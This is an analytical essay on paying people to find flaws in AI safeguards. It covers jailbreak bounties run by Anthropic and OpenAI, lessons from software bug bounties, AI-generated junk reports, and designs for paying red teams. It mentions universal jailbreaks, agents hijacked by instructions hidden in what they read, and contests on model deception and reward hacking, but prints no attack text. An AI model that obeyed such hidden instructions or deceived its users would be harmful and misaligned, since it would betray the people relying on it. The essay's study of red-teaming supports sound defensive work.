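### Higher prizes and fewer details

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased filter running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only invited testers could take part, many of them from the 2024 programme. When this round ended, Anthropic moved the testers to a new round on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks circulating on social media and forums. By 2026 its top reward had risen to $35,000, according to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of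 AI safety bug bounty programs*.

Anthropic has since replaced the filter. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. HackerOne supported the testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) also thanks FAR.AI and government testers in Britain and the United States for attacking various versions.

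Judged by hours alone, this is weaker evidence than the 2024 result. The calculation that gave 1,000 hours for the old prototype gives only about 570 for the new filter, because people spent less time testing it. Anthropic's comparison with its other designs is more informative. The new filter had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt of any technique the company had tested, and in a month of real use it refused only 0.05% of harmless requests. But Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what it paid the testers, so readers can't judge how much the testers stood to gain from succeeding.

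OpenAI's first biology bounty, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), began in July 2025 and covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks for users. A bounty for GPT-5 followed that September. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

| Programme | What testers attacked | Who could enter | Top reward |
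|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype filter, ten questions | Invited applicants | $15,000 per report |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Public demonstration, eight questions | Anyone | $20,000, first only |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased filter | Invited applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5, ten questions | Vetted experts | $25,000, first only |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex, five questions | Vetted experts | $25,000, first only |
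| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 |

### When only the first finder wins

A large prize can work out to a low hourly wage if only one person can win it. Suppose 50 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, each works 25 hours, and there is a 50% chance that any of them succeeds. Each earns $250 on average, or $10 an hour. A prize of $50,000 raises that to $20. If the bigger prize also attracts another 50 people, the average wage falls back towards $10, although the company gets twice as much searching.

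A prize for the first finder also gives testers little reason to report a second universal jailbreak, which might exploit a different weakness and need a different repair. It discourages them from sharing unfinished ideas that someone else could complete. OpenAI's July announcement mentions a reward for "a universal jailbreak" without repeating that it must be the first, so the ongoing programme may pay later finders too.

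Anthropic eased this problem in February 2025 by paying more than it had promised. Two of the four successful entrants qualified for the advertised prizes, worth $30,000 together, and the company gave the other two a total of $25,000. The $55,000 came to about $15 per hour of work. The extra money was generous and probably encouraged people to enter the next contest, but a tester deciding whether to give up two weeks' income can't count on a bonus that the company decides on afterwards.

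OpenAI pays considerably more for conventional security flaws, but only for exceptional ones. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that these can earn up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with new bonuses. Other critical flaws in the company's main products earn at most $30,000 before bonuses, less than a universal biology jailbreak. The security programme also suits regular testers better, because it pays more for well-prepared reports, gives larger bonuses to loyal testers, and sets aside extra money for testing new features.

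Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Poorly paid bounties could make that target easier to meet, because outsiders would have less reason to take part.

### The price of secrecy

Companies have good reasons to require non-disclosure agreements in these programmes. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous until the company has fixed it, and sometimes afterwards, because a variation may work on another company's model. A tester who published a jailbreak immediately might also do more harm than the bounty prevents.

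But OpenAI's agreement covers everything, including the failures. Its announcement of the $50,000 reward doesn't say how many people took part in the earlier rounds, how long they worked or whether any of them won. Outsiders can't tell from the increase alone whether OpenAI doubled the reward to encourage more effort because nobody was claiming it, or to find more weaknesses because testers had already broken the safeguards.

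Secrecy also changes who applies. An academic who needs publications gains little from a finding they can never publish, and someone who enjoys posting jailbreaks online can't share what they find. Both may prefer a smaller payment that lets them publish after the company fixes the flaw to $25,000 that requires their silence.

Anthropic's two early tests show that a company can publish useful numbers without revealing details that would help an attacker make a weapon. Anthropic reported the hours spent, the number of participants, the payments and the results for each question. Readers can use these figures to judge how strongly the unclaimed prize suggests that the safeguards worked.

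### Who decides what counts

The company that built the safeguard usually also judges whether someone has broken it. In the February challenge, Anthropic decided that two of the four people who answered every question had not used universal jailbreaks, and called a third case borderline. The automatic marker also wrongly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic later looked for these errors and published them, though most entrants had dealt with them by resubmitting.

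In June 2026, much more than a prize depended on how a reported bypass was judged. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

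Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

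Anthropic's technical argument is persuasive if its comparisons are right, because a jailbreak that unlocks nothing new adds little danger. But a company that has lost nearly three weeks of sales has a strong motive to classify the next jailbreak as minor too. Anthropic also rejected another researcher's public claim that month. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic found Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only information already in public sources. 0DIN, an independent bounty programme that pays for jailbreaks according to severity and impact, had earlier counted eleven. It has a business interest in a high count, as Anthropic does in a low one, but the two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic expected outsiders to find many minor jailbreaks and said only that nobody had found a universal one.

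A public scale would make such disputes easier to settle. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic's staff may raise the calculated rating but not lower it. This limits their ability to play down a jailbreak's severity, although they still choose the scores that go into the calculation.

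Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks at the same time, but neither of its announcements mentions payment. If testers were paid by this scale, they could earn more for reporting a technique that is already circulating than for an equally powerful one that nobody else knows about, because a jailbreak scores higher when attackers can easily find it. A jailbreak also gets a rating of 0 if other widely available tools can do the same thing, so the same break in the same filter would earn less as rival models improve, even though it might have taken just as much work to find. These scoring rules make sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but much less sense for deciding how much to pay the person who found it.

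### Failures that earn nothing

The biology bounties pay people for breaking a safeguard, not for discovering that a model is more capable of helping with a biological attack than its makers think. In Anthropic's 2024 test, for example, the markers compared each answer with one from an unprotected model, but the challenge did not test whether the unprotected answer would help someone make a weapon.

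In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a broader Safety Bug Bounty for the public. It pays for reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around account restrictions. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the tester can show plausible and material harm, so it rewards some discoveries of bad behaviour. Jailbreaks are out of scope except in the separate private contests.

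To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes and helps engineers confirm and fix the problem. But an attack that works on one agent in five could still hijack 2,000 of every 10,000 agents that encounter it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises the threshold on similar grounds, but notes that OpenAI will consider less reliable attacks if the tester proves that the impact is high and the result wasn't a one-off.

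OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tester therefore has less reason to look for problems that nobody knows how to fix. Under Anthropic's draft scale, by contrast, the lack of a quick fix is a reason for a higher rating.

OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities when the forum essay appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggests that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Without a public record of accepted and rejected reports, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart. Google's programme is similarly restricted, according to the essay. It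 pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws such as harmful actions by Google's systems and leaks of users' data, but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

A clearer exception was OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest for its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which offered $500,000 in prizes and invited entries on deception, sabotage and reward hacking. Anyone could download the model, so OpenAI had less reason for secrecy and outsiders could repeat each other's experiments. The public can't download most of the companies' strongest models.

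Contests run by third parties can widen the scope a little. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Kahn reports that this work now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and a route into paid testing. If skilled testers are getting scarcer, an unclaimed prize may increasingly mean that nobody with the necessary skills entered.

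Paying the public to demonstrate dangerous abilities would be difficult even with plenty of testers. Proving that a model can help a novice make a pathogen might take months of laboratory trials, and a company can't responsibly invite strangers to attempt it. Reports of bad behaviour are also hard to reward, because if a model deceives its user only once in a thousand conversations, the finding will fail almost any test of reproducibility. Gray Swan's private contests are closer to workable. They sometimes use models without safeguards, and the company vets the participants and binds them to secrecy.

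## What software bug bounties show about price, volume and false reports

AI companies have offered bounties for flaws in their safeguards for only a couple of years, and they keep most of the results secret. Software companies have paid outsiders to report security flaws for much longer, and researchers have studied the payment records of several large programmes. The records show that bounties find flaws cheaply if the time spent reading reports is not counted.

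### What a flaw costs

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the reward programs for two web browsers over three years. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, at $3,000 each. Outsiders found 28% of the flaws patched in Chrome during that period and 24% of those patched in Firefox.

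Google paid mostly small rewards, with a chance of a large one, and received reports of more than two and a half times as many flaws as Mozilla, which paid fixed rewards and spent nearly the same amount. But the pay scheme may not explain the gap, because the browsers also differed. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to its architecture.

Each programme cost about as much as one employee. According to Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers*, the study put the daily cost at $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for a developer on a browser security team. Google's best internal bug hunter found 263 flaws while the bounty paid for 371, and Mozilla's best found 48 while the bounty paid for 148. (Both bounty counts are lower than the totals above, so they must omit some payments.) If those two employees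 each cost about $500 a day, the Chrome bounty found about 1.5 times as many flaws per dollar as Google's best hunter, and the Firefox bounty about 2.3 times as many as Mozilla's. The study itself estimated that bounties are between 2 and 100 times more cost-effective than hiring, presumably in comparison with less skilled employees.

Part of the saving comes from not paying hunters who find nothing. Most people who earned a reward from either programme earned only one. Of the 82 outsiders who reported Chrome flaws, three made more than $80,000 over the three years.

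Later figures from a wider range of companies look similar. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, used public data from 2018 and 2019 and found that the average programme on HackerOne cost $230 a day and received 156 valid reports a year, or about $540 per report. They estimated that 13 of the 156 would be critical, which is probably too high. The estimate comes from a sample of publicly disclosed reports in which critical flaws earned $7,924 on average. A typical programme that received that mix of reports at those prices would pay out about $236,000 a year, nearly three times what the average programme spent.

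All of these figures leave out substantial costs. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) notes that the 2019 estimate excludes HackerOne's fees, the cost of managing the programme and the staff time spent sifting through reports. The Chrome and Firefox figures include rewards but not the labour of judging who deserves one.

The flaws that are easiest to find aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, 2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, argues that companies should give outsiders more reason to look for the kinds of flaws attackers are likely to exploit. A company that pays the same for every valid report can't expect bounty hunters to focus on those flaws.

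### Whether higher prices buy more

Elasticity measures how strongly supply responds to price. An elasticity of 0.2 means paying 10% more increases supply by 2%. If the elasticity is above 1, supply grows faster than the price.

Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's private records from 2014 to 2020, covering programmes that had received over 50,000 valid reports. They estimated that raising bounties by 10% would bring a typical programme 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. Such a programme received about four valid reports a month, so it would gain less than one a year. They conclude that hunters care largely about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. They think their estimate is too low because they couldn't account for how severe the flaws were. Their best model also left more than 60% of the variation unexplained.

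A bug bounty programme that keeps its prices fixed will find fewer flaws as it ages. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme at the 75th percentile for age receives 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, because hunters find the easy flaws first. New code offsets this decline, and new AI models presumably do too.

Google's July 2024 change to its rewards is a better test. The company raised its top reward for the most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left its lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

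| | Before | After | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs per month | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.2 |
| Average reward | $1,507 | $4,175 | |
| Top-tier bugs per month | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.2 |
| Average top-tier reward | $7,417 | $16,626 | |

Across all bugs, Google's result is close to HackerOne's. Google paid about $202,000 a month, up from about $53,000, and received 13 more bugs a month, so each extra bug cost about $11,500, nearly three times the new average cost per bug. But reports of top-tier bugs rose from one to ten every three months. Each extra top-tier bug cost about $17,600, hardly more than the new average for that tier, because Google had been getting almost none at the old price. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from 1.5 a month to 5.7.

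Most of the people capable of finding serious flaws seem to have been in the programme already. Veterans accounted for much of the increase in valuable bugs, and a few very productive newcomers accounted for the rest. The number of newcomers hardly changed. This fits what HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng, that beginners will work for exposure while the best hunters choose programmes that pay more.

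The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The top-tier elasticity is based on about two dozen bugs, and its margin of error runs from 2 to 32. The average reward also rose partly because people sent in better bugs, as well as because Google paid more for each kind. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme that October, the overall increase disappeared, though the increase in top-tier bugs remained. If Google drew its top new contributors away from other companies' programmes, the total number of bug reports across all companies may have risen by less than Google's did.

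If an AI company raised its rewards for all findings, it would probably get a modest number of extra ones at a high price. A large premium for a specific, serious kind of failure can change what skilled testers look for, provided the company can name that kind in advance.

### How much of what arrives is worthless

There is no good general figure for the share of bounty reports that are valid. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, of which 14% were invalid. But companies and hunters choose which reports to publish, and they have little reason to publish the bad ones. Programmes that anyone can enter attract about 3.5 times as many hunters as invitation-only ones and roughly ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng. At Google, most reports don't lead to a confirmed bug.

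The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that much other software relies on. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, 15–16% of reports in spring 2026 turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg estimates that about 43% of the year's reports described a genuine bug with no security consequences. The developers are glad to fix those bugs, but a bounty for vulnerabilities wouldn't pay for them.

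Checking costs depend heavily on this share. The cost of checking per real vulnerability is

cost of checking one report / share of reports that are real.

Suppose an engineer who costs $75 an hour takes two hours to check each report. If 15% of reports are real, the company spends $1,000 on checking for every vulnerability it confirms, almost twice the $540 that the average programme paid for a valid report in 2019. If only 5% are real, it spends $3,000. A company can therefore spend more on rejecting bad reports than on rewarding good ones, and the cost of rejecting them won't appear in its bounty budget.

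### Invented flaws and real ones

AI made this worse in 2025 by making false reports almost effortless to write. Stenberg estimates in his slides that "AI slop", meaning plausible but baseless reports, made up 30–70% of the reports curl received. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, describes several defences he tried. A form asking people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg announced in January 2026 that the bounty would end, and curl closed it on 1 February.

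Larger organisations had the same trouble. Bugcrowd, one of HackerOne's main rivals, reports in *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks in March 2026, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. The company says AI made convincing reports easy to produce but no easier to check. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for similar reasons, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

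In March 2026, curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, and *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes higher volume and higher quality since then. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI assistance. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk, but AI tools also improved a great deal over those months, so curl's experience doesn't show which mattered more.

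Good reports also create work. By late May, Stenberg was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had become worried about his working hours, he wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026). On 12 June, he reported in his weekly email that eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes a similar surge at the company, which protects WordPress sites. Submissions had grown by 453% since October 2025, and the share whose submitters said they had used AI had risen from 16% to about 66%. Wordfence pays the same whether or not AI was used, so submitters had no financial reason to lie about it.

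News coverage has tended not to distinguish false reports from real ones. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused in spring 2026. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* attributes the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. But HackerOne's statement, in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, attributes it to AI finding flaws faster than open-source developers could fix them. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost its funding for rewards because of the pause, though it still accepts reports.

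There has been the same confusion about Google's changes. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) announced in March that the company would no longer accept AI-generated reports in its open-source programme. But in the statement quoted in the article, Google asks for better proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system, because some AI-written reports had invented the way to trigger a bug or described bugs with little effect on security. It isn't clear that Google has refused a well-proven report because an AI helped to write it.

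Google then raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut its standard rewards for Chrome. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, Google said AI had made it easy to produce detailed Chrome reports of little value. It now wants short reports that show how to reproduce the bug, and it favours those that suggest a fix. Google still expects to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. These changes are roughly in line with the implications of Google's own study, because they shift money from plentiful reports to bugs that only a few people can find.

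Requiring proof filters out invented flaws, but it doesn't help when there are too few people to repair real ones. Paying for another finding then mostly lengthens the queue of repairs, so the next dollar is probably better spent on fixing. Stopping the search would still be unsafe, because attackers can use the same AI tools and don't have to wait for a release date. An AI company could quickly build up such a backlog if it paid a red team, human or automated, for every jailbreak and gave the safeguards team no extra staff.

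### Using AI to check the reports

Companies would like AI to check reports too. Zheng and colleagues tested this on public HackerOne reports, and GPT-5 classified 82% of them correctly. But 86% of the reports were valid, so accepting every report would have been right more often. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports in the main test. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on past decisions classified 88% of reports correctly and caught 43% of the invalid ones.

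GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, and the researchers gave it only the text of each report, without screenshots or the company's rules about what counted. A current model that could run the code and try the attack would surely do better. Still, the test shows how misleading overall accuracy can be when most reports in the sample are good. Tests of reviewers, human or AI, should include a realistic share of bad reports.

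### How hunters, employees and companies cheat

Some hunters pad their claims by exaggerating severity, resubmitting other people's published findings, or filing one flaw as several. Companies limit this by paying only the first person to report a flaw and by merging reports that have the same underlying cause. Rewards that rise steeply with severity also discourage splitting. On Walshe and Simpson's figures, someone who split one high-severity flaw into ten low-severity ones would earn $2,250 instead of $2,610. But steep rewards encourage people to label everything critical, so the company has to set the severity itself.

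Two people can find the same flaw independently, so duplicate reports aren't always dishonest. The second person to report the flaw is paid nothing for the same work. If a company takes months to fix its flaws, this will happen more often, and good hunters may leave.

Hunters can also hoard bugs. A hunter with a top-tier Google bug in June 2024 could have gained by waiting a month to report it. The main risk of waiting is that someone else reports the bug first. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites data from the research institute RAND showing that other people rediscovered under 1% of vulnerabilities within 90 days and about 40% within fourteen years. At the 90-day rate, holding back a $30,000 bug for three months costs less than $300 on average, so even a small chance of a price rise makes waiting worthwhile. AI has probably made hoarding riskier, because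 so many people now use similar tools on the same code.

A hunter may also sell a flaw to someone other than the company. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy working attacks often offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, though for a much narrower range of flaws. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical paper in Management Science, considers the same temptation, which is stronger when the bounty is low. Hunters also withhold flaws for reasons other than money. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top hunters, in which nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble.

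A programmer employed by the company could do something worse by planting a flaw, telling a friend where to find it and splitting the bounty. Software companies have some protection, because their records show who wrote each line and a second engineer usually has to approve it. Somebody might also notice if one hunter kept finding one programmer's mistakes. At an AI company, an engineer who built a filter wouldn't need to plant anything. They would already know its weak spots and could tell a friend about one without leaving a suspicious line of code.

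Companies can also plant flaws for honest reasons. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes adding artificial bugs to a bounty programme to make it more effective. The company would at least know that there was something to find, which it can't normally infer from an unclaimed prize.

The company running a bounty can abuse it too. In 2016 two hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged for the company to pay them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, and they signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber hid the theft from the people affected and from the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. The public learned of it a year later, after Uber had changed chief executives. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan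 of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony.

Uber's payment was a ransom, since the hackers had already taken the data and were threatening the company. But on paper it looked like a normal bounty, with a flaw, a reward and a promise of silence. AI companies' bounties for dangerous jailbreaks also involve secrecy, for better reasons, and outsiders can't check what a payment was for. Sending a list of all payments and findings to someone outside the security team, such as a board committee or a regulator, would make such concealment much harder without publishing any jailbreaks.

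### What the defences cost

Bounty platforms now use a range of rules against bad reports, many of which Oyama and colleagues list.

| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof | GitHub has required a working demonstration since May 2026 |
| Limits on newcomers | Immunefi allows one report a day until the first paid one |
| Deposits | Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam |
| Track record | Code4rena limits people whose past reports were poor |
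| Exclusion | Node.js blocks newcomers with no record, and Bugcrowd permanently bans mass submitters |

A small deposit can make it unprofitable to send junk reports in bulk. Suppose an AI-written report takes no effort and has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender makes an average of $5 per report and can profit by sending thousands. If the platform requires a $10 deposit and keeps it when a report is junk, the sender instead loses an average of about $5 per report. Cantina refunds the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith, so a careful hunter loses nothing, provided the reviewers can tell carelessness from an honest mistake.

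Stricter rules also drive away hunters a company wants. In Oyama and colleagues' model, hunters and attackers race to find the same serious flaws, and the rules make searching more expensive only for hunters. In their main example, a 36% rise in the cost of taking part cuts the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. Those who stay search harder and face fewer rivals, so each one's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The platform sees each remaining hunter succeed more often, even though attackers also find flaws first more often. Whether the company gains overall depends on how much it saves on checking, and the companies with the most to lose from an attack are the most likely to end up worse off.

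Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so their model shows how the rules could do harm but doesn't measure how much. The model also contains no junk reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. They do give a real example of the harm, in which the security firm GitGuardian reported some leaked private keys and reviewers closed the reports without paying because there was no proof that anyone could exploit the keys. Getting that proof would have meant attacking the system.

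Reputation scores have a similar drawback. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical reports that had received different verdicts, and found that hunters with better reputations tended to get the better verdict. A busy reviewer might reasonably trust someone who has been right before, but a few people who had never sent Google a report contributed a lot to its 2024 increase, and a rule like Node.js's could have excluded some of them.

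### Why AI failures are harder to buy

A software flaw usually has a definite trigger, so a reviewer who runs the same version of the program with the same input can often reproduce the crash the hunter found. Even so, curl's figures show that people who agree a bug is real often disagree about whether it is a security problem. AI models leave more room for disagreement, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, whether it is correct, and whether it adds anything to what a search engine would find.

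Reproducing an AI failure can take many attempts, because most models' output is partly random. If an attack works one time in five, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time and might reject an honest report. The reviewer would need 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The company may also have changed the model or its filters since the hunter found the problem.

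Repairing a model's weaknesses is harder still. A programmer can often fix a memory error by changing a few lines, then run the original attack again to confirm that it fails. A company that trains its model to refuse one jailbreak can't be sure whether it has removed the weakness or only taught the model to recognise that wording, and the training may make the model refuse harmless requests or change its behaviour elsewhere. Software companies avoid paying twice for one flaw by tracing reports to a common cause, but when two differently worded jailbreaks both work, often nobody can tell whether they exploit the same weakness. Paying for both encourages people to submit many variations, but if the company pays only for the first, they will stop sending in attacks that look similar, including some that would still work after the repair.

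## How to pay red teams, human and machine

A company that runs a bounty sets the prize and waits to see who enters. It has more control over a red team it hires, because it can pay for time as well as results, choose the people, and change the rules as it learns. If the red team is an AI system, the company can set the reward exactly, see what kinds of attacks result, and start again with a different reward.

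The most detailed published plan for paying human red teamers is in an appendix to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. This one is written for a hypothetical developer that wants to show its safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a fixed level, so the paper explains the reasons for the plan but reports no results from using it.

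### A wage and a bonus for measured risk

The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards. It pays them a flat wage, plus a bonus that rises with the amount of risk they demonstrate. The wage lets a contractor who has to pay rent spend weeks on an approach that may fail. The developer also runs a bounty that pays participants only for the harmful requests they get the model to answer.

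Clymer and colleagues worry that red teamers will get bored and stop looking for new attacks, so the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others. They also think red teamers shouldn't own shares in the developer or otherwise gain substantially from a release, since that would reward them for failing to break the safeguards.

The rule about dropping people is the weakest part of the plan. If a good contractor finds a working attack every two months on average, and the discoveries are independent, that contractor will find nothing in 61% of months. A developer that reviews its contractors monthly would therefore mostly be dismissing the unlucky ones. Over six months the chance of finding nothing falls to 5%, so an empty record starts to be evidence of poor work. Frequent reviews also push people towards attacks that are sure to produce a result before the next review.

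### How the score works

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Each contractor tries to get useful answers to them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from a model with no safeguards. The developer then plots each contractor's total score against the hours spent, and a steeper curve means weaker safeguards.

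During the main test, the developer tells contractors each time it would have banned their accounts and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't enforce the bans, because that would waste the contractors' time. Each penalty is the time a banned user would need to get a new account, which a separate team works out. If that takes eight hours, a contractor who spends ten hours on an attack and triggers three bans gets a time of 34 hours. A stealthier contractor who takes 20 hours and triggers no bans does better.

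The developer uses these curves to estimate risk. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the job takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If the red team's results suggest that getting 60 answers past the safeguards adds 90 days, the job takes 120. The developer estimates how many people would persist that long and how much harm they would do if they succeeded. A contractor who finds a way to halve the added 90 days cuts the total to 75. More people would persist for 75 days than for 120, which raises both the estimated risk and the contractor's bonus.

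This is a better measure than a count of jailbreaks because ten variations on a trick that all unlock the same answer add almost nothing to the score, while an attack that works on many requests adds a lot. The developer patches the safeguards every 24 hours, or sooner if a contractor gets three requests answered, so contractors can't keep earning from one discovery for long.

A contractor could still earn marks by exploiting the grader, as participants did in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. Clymer and colleagues let contractors submit as many answers as they like, subject to a rate limit. They also describe a stricter version that heavily penalizes wrong answers, because a real attacker who followed bad instructions would lose time too. The penalty makes the test more realistic, but it depends on contractors not knowing the right answers, and they will know them after months of working on the same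 requests.

The score also depends on the list of requests. A contractor who notices that the model can help with an attack not on the list gets no bonus for reporting it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a representative list when there are many routes to harm, and they describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. If, for example, the developer overestimates how quickly attackers give up, it will underestimate the risk and underpay the contractors who demonstrated it.

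The UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of Clymer's co-authors worked, recommends a more general procedure in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It says a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent, list the ones it plans to use, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered. The institute's summary of these five steps doesn't mention pay, so a developer could follow them all with an unmotivated red team that owned shares in the company. Clymer and colleagues build on the principles and treat the testers' incentives as part of the evidence, because if a red team had little reason to succeed, its failure to defeat the safeguards is weak evidence that they work.

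### Ten easy findings against one grave one

Most red teams don't have a risk model for calculating bonuses, so their managers have to choose something simpler. Suppose one tester reports ten minor jailbreaks that exploit two underlying weaknesses, and the company repairs both weaknesses. Another tester reports one universal jailbreak that the company doesn't yet know how to fix. The company rates the severity of each minor jailbreak at 1 point and the universal one at 30.

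| What the company pays | Ten minor jailbreaks | One universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per finding | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $500 per severity point | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $500 per severity point, once per weakness | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| $2,000 per weakness repaired | $4,000 | $0 |
| Once per weakness, plus 20% after a repair | $1,200 | $15,000, then $18,000 if repaired |

Weighting by severity doesn't fully solve the problem, because testers also consider how long the work takes and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the ten minor jailbreaks take 20 hours and are nearly certain to work, while the search for a universal one takes 200 hours and succeeds a quarter of the time. Paying by severity then gives the first tester $250 an hour and the second an average of about $19. Even if the company pays only once per weakness, the easy work earns $50 an hour. The universal jailbreak would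 have to be worth $40,000, or 80 points, to match that rate.

The company may not have to go that far, because easy weaknesses run out if it pays for each only once. But a mild weighting for severity won't do much. A company that paid in proportion to Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale for cyber jailbreaks would pay more for five findings rated 1 than for one rated 4.

Clymer and colleagues suggest another way to stop testers from collecting easy successes. The developer can sort its requests into the stages of an attack and score each tester by the stage where they got the fewest answers. Someone who got 20 answers about the first of four stages and none about the others would score 0, while someone who got three answers about each would score 3. This makes sense if an attacker needs every stage. If attackers can get help with the other stages elsewhere, the first tester may have found the more dangerous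 weakness.

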